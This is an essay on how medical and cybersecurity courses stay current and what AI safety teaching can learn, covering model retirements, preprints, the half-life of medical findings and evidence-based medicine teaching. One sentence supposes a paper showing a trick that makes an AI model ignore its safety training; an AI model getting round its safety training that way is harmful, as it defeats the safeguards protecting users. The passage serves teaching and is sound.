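# How medicine and cybersecurity keep their courses current, and what AI safety teaching can take from them

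## What it means for a course to go out of date

A course goes out of date when it teaches what competent practitioners no longer rely on, or leaves out something they have come to need. Teachers of AI safety met this problem more recently than medical schools and cybersecurity programmes, which have dealt with it for decades. Their remedies range from rewriting shared standards to teaching students to judge new studies for themselves.

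AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part concerned with making systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses a wider definition that refers to human intentions, values or norms, with the context determining whose. BlueDot has run alignment courses since 2022. According to BlueDot's *course portfolio vision*, the organisation judged these courses not comprehensive enough after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3.

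### Why AI safety teachers ask the question

Much AI safety research first appears as preprints, papers made public before peer review, the check by other specialists that precedes acceptance by a journal or conference. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to peer-reviewed papers, acknowledges that this limit excludes a significant part of the field, including the online forums where some of its communities do much of their arguing. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring models, and 36% of them exist only as preprints. One of these, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Preprints are also common in public comments to regulators on AI rules, where they made up 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%), according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

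AI companies are the other early source. They publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests the company ran on it. Bengio and Clare's survey puts an asterisk on any reference that an AI company published or that mostly company-affiliated researchers wrote. It lists twelve language systems as examples, and eleven of their references have the asterisk. A teacher explaining what current systems do will often have only the developer's own account to assign.

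Companies also withdraw the models themselves. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) rechecks a census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. That is longer than the "few months" sometimes quoted, but part of that time passes before the research is published. In biomedicine, where researchers now use language models heavily, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) finds a median of 538 days between a paper's publication and its model's retirement. It also finds that 42% of mentions concerned a model that had already been retired at publication or was due to be retired within two years.

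The gap can be much shorter. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit, reports measurements made between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it had originally named were gone. A model retired by one provider may still be available from another. Anthropic retired two Claude models on its own services in February 2026, while Google Cloud kept later shutdown dates for them. Still, a student who wants to repeat a published result may have no model left to run it on.

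### Four ways content ages

"Out of date" covers several different faults, and a teacher would repair each of them differently.

Some claims that a course teaches turn out to be false. For much of the twentieth century, medical students learned that stress and excess acid cause stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, reported evidence that a bacterium was responsible, and doctors now treat most ulcers of this kind with antibiotics. The old explanation was wrong, so lecturers could correct their courses only by replacing it.

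The growth of medical literature can make courses seem to go out of date more often than they do. Coates (2025), in *Precision education*, gives the doubling time of medical knowledge as 50 years in 1950 and about 73 days in 2021, but one of the two articles cited for those figures dates from 2011, so it cannot contain a measurement of 2021. More importantly, doctors do not lose confidence in half of what they know each time the number of publications doubles. *The augmented physician* explains that much of the growth consists of subspecialty refinements, exploratory findings and studies of uneven quality, while the core frameworks for conditions such as hypertension and diabetes stay stable over long periods of practice. Medical researchers have separately measured how long individual findings survive.

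Other claims remain true but stop mattering. *Designing a Hardware Reverse Engineering Course* (Karadağ, Paar and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine rounds of an undergraduate cybersecurity course in which students work out how a chip functions without its design documents. The teachers added a watermarking scheme in the third round and later removed it to make room for newer research, such as work on manipulating the files that configure reprogrammable chips. They give the 14-week timetable as the reason and report no flaw in the scheme.

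Material of this sort tends to stay in courses because nobody can point to a mistake in it. *Challenges to current medical education and practice* notes that medical courses add new subjects readily but are reluctant to remove old ones. When *Curricular Redundancy in Medical Undergraduate Course* asked 71 teachers, residents and students in India about redundant topics, many wanted to keep an overview of obsolete material rather than drop it altogether. Karadağ and colleagues say more bluntly that a course that keeps adding material also has to remove some, or the workload becomes unmanageable.

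A course can also be out of date because it lacks something important, even if everything in it is correct and useful. Baumgartner, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Barriers to Curriculum Adaptation for Rapidly Changing Knowledge in Medical Education*, interviewed 14 people who plan or run the curriculum at the medical universities of Vienna and Innsbruck. All of them thought that digital medicine belonged in the degree and that the current curriculum did not prepare students for it well enough. A teacher could check every slide without finding this gap. It persists partly because digital medicine belongs to no single specialty, so no department is responsible for adding it.

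Finally, a course can go out of date because a rule or document it describes has been replaced. Austrian patients have long been free to go straight to a specialist or a hospital. In 2023 the country adopted the policy "digital before outpatient before inpatient", which sets a new order for where care should begin. One interviewee in Innsbruck was certain that it would change the doctor's job and believed that the curriculum did not yet include it. A lecture on the older arrangement was accurate when it was written, but the health system now expects something different of doctors and patients. Teachers of AI policy face this problem constantly. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes the rules of the EU, China and other jurisdictions as "moving, sometimes conflicting targets".

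These faults can overlap. Suppose a paper shows that a trick makes an AI model ignore its safety training, and the company then retires the model. The claim is still true of that model, but whether it still matters depends on whether newer models behave the same way, which the original paper cannot settle. If they do not, the result may be worth keeping as history or as an example of method, but misleading as a description of current models.

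### The parts of a course that can change

A curriculum includes facts, skills that students should acquire, readings, exercises and some form of assessment. A teacher can update any one of these without changing the rest.

Facts and readings are the most obvious parts of a course to go out of date. Skills should last longer if the teacher chooses them well. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) argues that AI tools change too quickly for training on a particular platform to keep its value, and organises its teaching around the stages of a literature review instead. Coates similarly argues that doctors can no longer be stores of knowledge and have to become curators of it. The argument is plausible, but neither work measures how long these skills last.

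Exercises also go out of date because they depend on things that have to keep working. Students in the hardware course struggled with the programming language C++ and asked for Python, which the teachers then adopted for the projects. Exercises on analysing chip images began on paper and moved to software once research partners had licensed the tools. An AI safety exercise needs a model that is still available and code that still runs, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* classes 137 of the code repositories in its catalogue as stale. After only three months of progress in the field, BlueDot replaced specific readings and exercises but left most of the course's structure alone, according to a footnote in its *june 2024 alignment course updates* (2024).

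Assessment can change without any change in the subject. Karadağ and colleagues began with no final exam because the regulations didn't require one. They introduced a written exam when the course became graded, then replaced it with an online oral exam during the COVID-19 pandemic, which inflated grades. Next they tried a longer final project, which tested practical skill better but added a great deal of marking, made cheating hard to prevent and raised doubts about fair retakes. By the ninth round they had returned to a written exam, with projects during the term. Much of the revision in this course addressed workload and missing background knowledge, so a teacher who judges how fast a field moves by counting revisions will overestimate its speed.

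### Who can force an update

Teachers can usually update a course the fastest. All six people who have taught the hardware course were active researchers in the field and could add a new technique the next time the course ran. In Vienna too, most interviewees told Baumgartner and colleagues that lecturers and module coordinators start most changes. This works well within one module but badly when a new subject needs hours that someone else holds, which can take one to two years of discussion. Innsbruck, where the vice-rector for teaching often starts changes and works closely with the curriculum commission, handles such disputes more efficiently. Neither university has a formal process for comparing content across modules.

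A new textbook edition can bring many courses up to date at once, if someone writes it. Karadağ and colleagues found few textbooks to build on and observe that textbooks in fast-moving fields soon fall behind. Putting material online does not by itself keep it current. *How to improve medical education website design* reports that dozens of medical schools built online teaching resources in the early 1990s and that most had stopped maintaining them by the end of the decade. The team behind the article requires its module authors to update their content every year.

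Guideline bodies and professional societies publish lists of what they think every graduate should know. Forty-one experts in geriatric medicine from 29 European countries agreed on 70 learning outcomes through three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and revise their own. *Contention over undergraduate medical curriculum content* treats this as careful work but also as part of a problem, since surgeons, palliative care teams and others want their subjects taught in the same few years. Such a list helps a teacher who already wants to change something, but it does not free any teaching hours.

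Accreditors have more power, because they decide whether a programme keeps its official recognition, but how much they use it depends on what they check. Austrian law requires university teaching to comply with the current state of knowledge, but it doesn't specify topics or a procedure for renewal. A new lecture needs approved learning objectives, which state what students should be able to do afterwards. Baumgartner and colleagues found that after approval, nobody monitors whether these objectives still make sense.

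Examiners put more direct pressure on courses, because students want to pass. The United Kingdom has introduced a Medical Licensing Assessment for new graduates, and *Modernizing undergraduate medical education by bringing public health into focus* reports a debate over what core content it should test. Such an exam can lead every medical school to teach a new topic, or to keep teaching an old one if the examiners are slow to change the exam.

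A course can go out of date when employers start to want skills it doesn't teach. *WIP* (2026), a work-in-progress paper on software engineering competencies, warns that the committees that write curriculum and competency guidelines may struggle to keep up with the AI skills that industry wants from graduates. It adds that some universities may not find staff with enough experience to teach these skills.

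Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that both Austrian universities depend mainly on such external triggers and have no systematic review of their own. Several interviewees defended a slow pace, and one argued that digital tools change so fast that it makes sense to wait and see how they develop. But doctors already meet patients who use those tools and want advice on them. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for governments and call it the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and delay may leave people exposed to harm. A teacher's mistakes do less harm and are easier to undo, which is a reason to lean towards including new material earlier, as long as students learn how weak the evidence is.

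### Judging what to let in

Medicine has standard terms for the work of judging how weak evidence is. Critical appraisal means checking a study's design, size and biases to decide how far to believe it. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method, so that a reader can see what the reviewers looked for and what they left out. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) used a structured search of English-language articles from January 2018 to July 2023, but states that it is not a systematic review. Preprints were prevalent in its results, and it advises caution with their findings, even when the preprints are highly cited.

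Peer review is an imperfect shortcut for judging papers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* does not treat it as a proxy for quality, and 401 of the 921 distinct preprints it traced later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The final share will probably be higher, because recent preprints have had less time to reach one. A course that admitted only reviewed papers would therefore include many of the same papers, but later. A course that admits preprints needs teachers who can appraise them. As *Do we pay enough attention to science in medical education?* recalls, the first guide in the Best Evidence Medical Education series, from 1999, set a realistic standard: a teacher need not be a researcher, but must be able to appraise the available evidence and come to a decision.

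### Why medicine and cybersecurity

Medicine has the longest record to learn from. Its researchers have estimated how long published findings remain valid. Its schools teach evidence-based medicine, which bases care on the best available research, clinical judgement and the patient's wishes. Groups that write clinical guidelines have begun to revise their recommendations continuously, one at a time. In 2020, medical schools also had to teach about COVID-19 while many of the new studies were available only as preprints. AI safety courses face this difficulty all the time.

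Cybersecurity also resembles AI safety in that its subject keeps changing. The human body is much the same as it was fifty years ago, so a medical finding usually goes out of date because someone has studied the body better. But attackers change their methods when defenders learn to stop them, so a correct lesson can stop being useful because it worked. Cybersecurity educators have responded with revised curriculum standards, professional certificates that expire, and courses that teach from current attacks. AI models are also made by people who keep changing them, so on this point cybersecurity is probably the closer precedent.

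## How long medical findings last

Medical students often hear at their welcome lecture that half of what they are about to learn will turn out to be wrong, and that nobody knows which half. *The Ongoing Biomedical Revolution Created by Rethinking How to Learn* (2025) attributes one version of the saying to David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, who said half would be wrong or out of date within five years of graduation. A BMJ (2014) blog post quotes another version, in which half of the teaching will be "wrong, or inaccurate", but gives no time limit. Clough (2002), in *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*, said half would be wrong by the time students retire, and called the saying official because a French team had just measured how long medical conclusions last.

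These versions differ by several decades, and only Clough's is based on a measurement. Even that one is overstated, because the French team studied conclusions from research papers about liver disease. A medical degree also includes much anatomy and physiology that hardly changes between generations.

### The 73-day claim

The other popular figure is the doubling time of medical knowledge. Densen (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education*, gave it as 50 years in 1950, seven years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 0.2 years, or 73 days, for 2020. He introduced these figures with "it is estimated" and cited no source. He also did not define medical knowledge, so a reader cannot tell whether he meant papers, facts or treatments.

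Densen's doubling time of 73 days does not fit the rest of his paragraph. He expected students who graduated in 2020 to experience four doublings, but that rate gives five in 2020 alone. Four doublings multiply a quantity by 16, so what students learned at the start of the decade would be about one-sixteenth of the total at its end. This is probably where his other much-quoted figure comes from, that the first three years of medical school would amount to 6% of what was known by 2020.

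In a 2018 talk, Michael Pitt, a professor of paediatrics at the University of Minnesota, applied the short doubling time to medical students. According to MedCity News' *What needs to change in medical education to prepare clinicians of the future* (2018), he said that a student starting that year could see as many as 20 doublings. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million. Nobody believes that doctors knew a million times more in 2022 than in 2018, so the claim can be rejected without looking at data.

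The 73-day figure spread anyway. For *Medical misinformation and “The Bellman’s Fallacy” in the Internet Era*, Tabor searched Google for the doubling time of medical knowledge in August 2023 and found twenty relevant results. Nineteen gave 73 days, and of those, fourteen cited Densen and five cited no source. Tabor names the error after the Bellman, a character in a Lewis Carroll poem who insists that whatever he says three times is true.

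The details also changed as people copied the claim. A 2023 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* cited Densen for a doubling time of under 75 days but moved it back to 2010, as Tabor points out, while Coates dated it to 2021. *The Rare Bone Disease TeleECHO Program* reported Densen's 6% projection as what had happened over the decade. Monroe (2016), in *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education*, opened with the 73 days as a reason for teaching students to direct their own learning, which may be a good idea even though the premise is false.

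*The augmented physician* distinguishes a growing literature from changing clinical principles, and it applies the doubling times to "indexed medical information" instead of knowledge. Researchers can count publications, but even from a perfect count a teacher would learn only how much there is to read. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, told The Hospitalist that "the vast majority of new studies are either wrong or not useful". If he is even roughly right, most new papers do not replace anything that students learn. To find out how fast established findings fail, researchers have to recheck old ones.

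### Checking old conclusions

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, the French team of Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 articles about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults, published between 1945 and 1999, mostly in *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*. From each abstract they copied the one conclusion that best summed up the findings, replacing outdated terms. Six liver specialists read the conclusions in random order, without knowing the year, journal, authors or method, and marked each one as still true, obsolete but not false, or false.

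*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team repeated the exercise in 2009 with five specialists. By then 284 conclusions (60%) still counted as true, 90 (19%) as obsolete and 100 (21%) as false. The half-life of the findings, meaning the time until half of the published conclusions have been judged false, obsolete or in need of revision, was 45 years.

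The researchers estimated this number with survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long things last when some have not yet failed by the end of the study. Medical statisticians use it for patients who are still alive when a trial closes. An average of how long the 190 failed conclusions lasted would have left out the 284 that were still standing, and nobody knows when those will fail, if they ever do.

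The usual version, the Kaplan-Meier method, works as follows. Suppose researchers follow ten conclusions and the first fails five years after publication, so 90% survive. Two others come from papers that are only eight years old when the study ends, so they leave the calculation at eight years without counting as failures. Seven conclusions remain, and one of them fails at ten years. Six out of seven survive that step, so the estimate falls to 90% × 6/7, or about 77%. Repeating this for each later failure produces a curve, and the half-life is the age at which the curve crosses 50%.

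The method requires the date of each failure, and this was a weakness of the liver study. The first version counted every failed conclusion as lasting until the specialists judged it in 2000, so a claim from 1950 that doctors abandoned in 1960 would have lasted 50 years. After critics objected, the team estimated the year in which each conclusion had failed. That should have shortened the half-life, but the 2010 paper again gives 45 years and does not explain why. It also reports that 85% of all conclusions survived for 20 years, but that between 87% and 92% survived for 25 years in each of the three types of study it covers. The share that survives cannot rise over time, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The half-life is best read as "several decades".

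The study's comparisons may be more useful to a teacher than the half-life itself. Of the negative conclusions, which typically report that a treatment made no difference, 72% survived for 50 years, compared with 40% of the positive ones. Among randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, the 2002 paper found a wider gap of 68% against 14%. Poynard and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many positive results were false to begin with. Obsolescence must also play a part, since better drugs can replace a drug that works, and the specialists rated 25% of positive conclusions as obsolete but only 2% of negative ones.

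The team had expected findings from studies with better methods to last longer, but found no clear evidence that they did. This is a difficult result for evidence-based medicine, though it may partly reflect the sample, because a highly selective journal had already chosen most of the articles.

### What counts as a failure

Other researchers have reached very different numbers, mostly because they asked a different question. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, and looked for the first sign that each needed updating. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in effect size, for a main outcome or for deaths. A qualitative signal could be new information about harm, or a caveat that would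 affect a doctor's decision.

A signal appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time to the first signal was 5.5 years. It appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, within one year for 15%, and before publication for 7%.

The 5.5 years that Shojania and colleagues found measures how soon a careful author would want to revise a review, which one would expect to happen long before its conclusions become false. Monroe reads it instead as the time for which research information stays relevant. A review that needs a new warning about side effects may still be right that the drug works. A review may even need updating because a new trial strengthens its original message, for example by making a doubtful benefit statistically significant. The liver specialists would have marked many of these reviews' conclusions as still true.

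Far fewer findings fail under a narrower definition. In family medicine, researchers compared the results of 408 randomised trials from 2002 to 2005 with what an online clinical reference said on the same topics in 2019. They counted a reversal only when a positive result had become negative or a negative one positive. They found 35 reversals, or 9%, over 12 to 17 years. In 18 cases a treatment that had looked better turned out not to be, and in 17 a treatment that had looked useless turned out to help. A drug that still worked but had been replaced by a better one would not count as a reversal, although the liver specialists could have called it obsolete.

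Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) used even stricter criteria in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*. They compared successive editions of guidelines on 129 topics from 1990 to 2019, and counted a reversal only when the newer edition advised against something the older one had recommended, without replacing it with a new recommendation. They found eleven reversals. Each guideline makes many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be well below eleven in 129.

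One of the eleven concerned pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested that doctors consider it, based on one trial in which fewer patients died on the drug. By 2018 the college had nine more trials and two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials) to cite, and it concluded that the evidence did not support using the drug. One of the meta-analyses did find a short-term survival benefit, but from low-quality evidence. For those eight years, a lecturer who taught the 2010 advice would have been following the current guideline.

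The half-life depends on the method of calculation as well as the definition. An earlier study of surgical papers, which Poynard and colleagues cite, also produced a half-life of 45 years. But when 15 senior surgeons judged 293 statements from surgical articles, the resulting half-life was 200 years, even though they considered only 137 of the statements (47%) to be true. The researchers estimated that acceptance fell by 0.25% for each year of a statement's age, then calculated how long it would take to lose half at that rate. The 200-year figure is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the data and does not mean that half of the statements will still be true in two centuries.

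### Which findings researchers test

The highest failure rates come from trials of treatments that doctors already use. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They found 396 medical reversals, meaning established practices that a randomised trial showed to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

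How common reversals appear depends on what they are counted against. The 396 reversals make up 6% of the 7,036 original articles the three journals published in those years, and 13% of the 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. But 1,373 of those trials tested something new, so they could not be reversals. Of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, 24% were reversals. Earlier counts of this kind range as high as 46%.

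The 24% figure can't be read as the share of all established practice that is useless, because researchers run large trials of common treatments when they have some reason to doubt them, and leading journals are more likely to publish surprising results. It also doesn't measure how long practices last, since a practice might have been in use for five years or a century before its trial. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 practices had no systematic review.

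Many of the practices had never had good evidence behind them. National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg, although few trials had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. A trial of about 2,500 such patients then found clots in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5% against 1%). Doctors had extended the use of the stockings beyond the evidence, so no sound finding about stroke patients went out of date.

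Researchers retest some findings much more often than others. In the study of systematic reviews, reviews on cardiovascular topics produced signals at 2.7 times the rate of the others, perhaps largely because heart disease attracts so many trials. The family-medicine researchers did not separate trials that later work had confirmed from trials with no later work, so some of their stable findings may never have been retested. Ioannidis followed up clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations and found that about a quarter had not been repeated.

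### Whether the half-life is a real half-life

Radioactive material has a half-life because its atoms decay at a constant rate, so an atom that has lasted a century is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one. If findings behaved the same way, the share surviving after t years would be 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, and h alone would describe the whole curve. This exponential pattern is easy to check against the two studies that followed findings over time.

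| Set of findings | Age | Failed, if the rate were constant | Failed, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews (median 5.5 years) | At publication | 0% | 7% |
| | 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| | 2 years | 22% | 23% |
| Liver conclusions (half-life 45 years) | 20 years | 27% | 15% |
| | 40 years | 46% | 48% |

A constant failure rate seems to fit the reviews well at two years, but this is partly luck. It cannot explain why 7% had failed before anyone could read them. This happened because authors stop searching for trials long before a review appears, and the median gap between the last search and indexing was 1.4 years. Counted from the last search, only 4% of the reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. Adding the gap to the median time to failure gives a half-life of roughly seven years from the search, and a constant rate would then predict 18% within two years. So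 failures begin slowly, which makes sense because a review is current on the day its authors stop searching and new trials take years to run.

The liver conclusions depart further from the pattern. At 20 years the measured survival was 85%, with a margin of error from 83% to 89%, while the constant rate predicts 73%. The conclusions failed at about 0.8% a year in their first two decades and about 2.5% a year in the next two. The faster failure later on may reflect the papers' era rather than their age, because only papers from before 1970 were 40 years old by 2009, and their methods were weaker than those of later papers.

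The follow-up from 2000 to 2009 is another test, and the only one in which the team tracked conclusions forward in time. In 2000 the specialists considered 285 conclusions true. At a constant rate with a half-life of 45 years, about 37 of these should have failed in the next nine years, but only three did. (Two other conclusions went from false or obsolete back to true.) The specialists may have been slow to give up conclusions they had already accepted, because they were revising earlier verdicts instead of starting afresh, and it took three of the five to change one. The difference is still very large, and is a reason not to use the 45-year half-life to predict how many findings will fail in any particular decade.

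### What a teacher can infer

None of these studies supports the five-year version of the saying. In the liver literature, about 15% of conclusions failed within 20 years, and about half of all failures were conclusions that had become obsolete without being false. A lecturer who inherits ten-year-old slides on an established subject can expect most of the claims to hold, and should spend more time looking for omissions than for errors.

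Summaries need checking more often than the findings they contain. Nearly a quarter of the systematic reviews a course assigns may need some revision two years after publication. The date of the last search, normally given in the methods section, is a better guide to a review's age than its publication date. Reviews that combined more than the median of 13 trials went longer before showing signs that they needed updating, while those whose original trials disagreed with one another showed such signs about twice as fast.

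Carefully filtered findings seem to last much longer. The family-medicine trials came from a service that scans 102 journals each month and keeps only studies that have a low risk of bias and measure something patients care about, such as pain or survival. If findings reversed at a constant rate, 9% in 12 to 17 years would mean a half-life of roughly 90 to 125 years, at least twice that of the liver conclusions. The true gap is probably smaller, because the family-medicine study did not count obsolete findings, and three of its researchers were paid to write the service's summaries. The liver study also found no benefit from better methods, which suggests that quality alone does not guarantee that a finding will last. But the service selected for relevance as well as quality, and a teacher who chooses readings by both standards can reasonably expect most of them to outlast several versions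 of the course.

The studies also suggest presenting some claims more cautiously, such as those based on a single positive trial, or claims that a common practice works when no one has tested it in the patients who now receive it. Null results from good trials deserve more space in lectures than they usually get, since they were among the longest-lasting conclusions.

All of this evidence comes from established medical specialties, where researchers had decades to find the errors. Such a curve cannot yet be drawn for a subject only a few years old, as COVID-19 was in 2020 and much of AI safety is now. A teacher who finds that few results in a new subject have been overturned should first check how many anyone has tried to repeat.

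## Evidence-based medicine: teaching students to find and judge evidence

Lecturers cannot tell medical students which of today's findings will prove wrong, but they can teach them to check findings for themselves. Most of that teaching is now called evidence-based medicine (EBM). *Spotlight on mentoring undergraduate medical students using evidence-based medicine* (Foguem and Manckoundia, 2026) credits Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada with first describing EBM in 1990. David Sackett had already spent years at McMaster teaching doctors how to read research papers. In 1992 Guyatt's Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group presented the idea to a wide readership in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, as "a new approach to teaching the practice of medicine".

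The 1992 paper opens with a junior doctor whose patient has had a first seizure and wants to know how likely another one is. In one version, a senior colleague tells her the risk is high, the consultant agrees, and she passes this on to the patient without being able to say how high. In the other, she searches the literature, finds a study of similar patients, checks its methods and gives him figures. This takes her half an hour, including the trip to the library.

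The group argued against training in which students memorised how diseases work, then relied on that knowledge and on their seniors to choose treatments. It still wanted students to learn these facts. A doctor who doesn't know that a stroke can lead to blood clots in the legs won't think to ask how to prevent them. But the group held that reasoning from mechanisms and personal experience was not enough to justify a treatment, so students should learn the rules for judging studies as part of their clinical training. For course planners, the advantage is that these rules change more slowly than the findings. Researchers may have revised the figures for seizure risk since 1992, but a doctor would check a new study of that risk in much the same way.

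According to a BMJ editorial, *What's the E for EBM?*, citations on evidence-based medicine (EBM) in Medline, the main index of medical journal articles, rose from one in 1992 to more than 13,000 in 2004. By then, professional bodies had moved from debating whether to teach EBM to debating how.

### One question through the five steps

*Methods of teaching evidence-based practice* (Howard, Diug and Ilic, 2022) lists the steps as ask, acquire (search for the evidence), appraise, apply and assess. The compression stockings trial, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted as a reversal, is a good example because its results conflicted with the guidelines.

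A student has to turn a doubt into a question specific enough to answer by searching a database. "Do stockings help?" is too vague. Teachers usually have students specify the patients, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). The question then becomes, "In people who have just had a stroke, do thigh-length compression stockings, compared with no stockings, prevent blood clots in the leg?"

Teachers commonly recommend that the student then search for a guideline or systematic review before looking at individual studies. At the time, a student would have found the guidelines that recommended the stockings, and stopping there would have led to the wrong answer. A more careful student would have checked the evidence behind the recommendation, seen how thin it was, and kept searching until they found the trial.

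Appraisal begins with whether to believe the trial at all. The student checks that chance decided who wore the stockings, that the researchers accounted for nearly everyone who entered, and that the people looking for clots did not know which patients had worn them. If the answers are satisfactory, the next thing to work out is how large the effect was. Clots appeared in 10.5% of patients without stockings and 10% of those with them. The absolute risk reduction is the first figure minus the second:

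10.5% − 10% = 0.5 percentage points

The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must have the treatment for one of them to benefit. It is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction:

1 ÷ 0.005 = 200

On these figures, 200 patients would have to wear the stockings to prevent one clot, but that estimate is uncertain. With about 1,250 patients in each group, chance could shift the difference by about 2.4 percentage points in either direction, so the trial is compatible with anything from roughly three fewer clots per 100 patients to two more. The evidence of harm is clearer. Adverse events affected 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without, a difference of 4 points, so about one more patient will have an adverse event for every 25 who wear them (1 ÷ 0.04 = 25).

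Students also learn to be wary of results given only as relative reductions. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter. Among patients whose risk is 20%, it falls to 15%, so 20 patients have to take the drug for one to benefit. This figure is called the number needed to treat. Among patients whose risk is 2%, it falls to 1.5%, and the number needed to treat is 200. A student therefore needs to know the patient's own risk as well as the result of the trial.

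To apply the evidence, a doctor considers whether it fits the patient and what the patient wants. The stockings are more likely to harm someone with fragile skin than the average person in the trial. Since even the average patient gained little or nothing, the doctor would normally leave the stockings off and consider other ways of preventing clots.

The last step is to look back at the question, the search and the decision, and consider what to do better next time. Teachers rarely test this step. *What are the effects of teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)* (Bala, Poklepović Peričić and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of the available assessment tools, which found that validated tests most often covered appraisal and that none covered looking back.

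### Journal clubs, written appraisals and ward rounds

In a journal club, a small group meets regularly to discuss a research article. The format is old and cheap, but the results vary. Coomarasamy and Khan (2004), in *What is the evidence that postgraduate teaching in evidence based medicine changes anything?*, describe a randomised trial from 1988 in which a journal club improved junior doctors' scores on a knowledge test but not their self-reported reading habits. In another study, a club that met for 90 minutes a week for 12 weeks did not change knowledge, skills or behaviour. Members of a third club, which chose its questions from patients they were treating, reported improvements in their knowledge, attitudes and reading, but the study had no control group.

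Journal clubs seem to work about as well online as in person. One of the reviews that Bala and colleagues examined found face-to-face clubs better for skills, but a randomised trial with 441 participants found no difference. *What's the E for EBM?* lists teaching critical appraisal, emphasising original research papers and providing free food among the things that keep attendance high.

Teachers also ask students to write appraisals. A common form is the critically appraised topic, a page or two in which the student states a clinical question, summarises the best evidence they found (often a single paper) and judges how far to trust it. Writing one makes a student commit to an answer and gives the teacher something to mark. Howard and colleagues include a trial in which 127 American medical students completed such appraisals. Some had learned the method in a one-hour lecture session and others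 from a 90-minute module they worked through alone, and the two groups did equally well.

The educational prescription is a similar exercise, in which the student takes a question about a real patient, finds the evidence and reports back. *Face-to-face versus online clinically integrated EBM teaching in an undergraduate medical school* (Kumaravel, Stewart and Ilic, 2022) compared 45 British students taught face to face with 20 taught online. The face-to-face group scored 2.28 points higher on their prescriptions, but the groups did not differ significantly in the final examinations.

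On the wards, teaching starts from a patient. In one of the trials that Coomarasamy and Khan reviewed, librarians taught junior doctors to frame questions from that day's ward round and search for answers. In another, doctors joined daily rounds devoted to finding and judging evidence about their patients. A third study found that a two-hour round, led every other week by a specialist and an epidemiologist, changed treatment and local guidelines. This kind of teaching needs senior doctors who can do it, and *Teaching trainers to incorporate evidence-based medicine (EBM) teaching in clinical practice* (Thangaratinam, Barnfield and colleagues, 2009) describes a European project to train them.

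### Whether the teaching works

Coomarasamy and Khan separated four outcomes: knowledge, skills, attitudes and behaviour. For example, a doctor who knows about the number needed to treat can say what it means, and one with the skill can calculate it from the figures in a paper. The doctor's attitude has changed when they recognise, without prompting, that the number differs for patients at different risk. Their behaviour has changed when they look up the figures and use them to decide on treatment.

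They found 23 studies of qualified doctors and other postgraduates: four randomised trials, seven non-randomised controlled studies and 12 that compared people before and after a course. Eighteen evaluated standalone courses, and five evaluated teaching integrated into clinical work. The table gives the number of studies that found an improvement, out of those that looked for one. The last column counts only the studies of integrated teaching that used a measure other than the participants' own ratings.

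| Outcome | Standalone courses | Integrated teaching | Integrated studies with an outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10 of 15 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Skills | 3 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Attitudes | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 3 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 2 |

Coomarasamy and Khan concluded that standalone courses improved only knowledge, while integrated teaching improved knowledge, skills, attitudes and behaviour. They recommended moving the teaching out of the classroom. They gave most weight to the randomised trials, and neither of the two trials of standalone courses found any change in behaviour.

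The last column of the table makes this conclusion much weaker. In both studies, the doctors who learned on the wards rated their own knowledge, whereas six of the ten standalone gains in knowledge came from written tests. So the review was partly comparing tests with self-ratings. The only standalone study that observed behaviour, using recordings of trainees talking to their supervisors, found an improvement. The review also included no studies that measured patients' health, and its two authors declared that they had grants to teach EBM.

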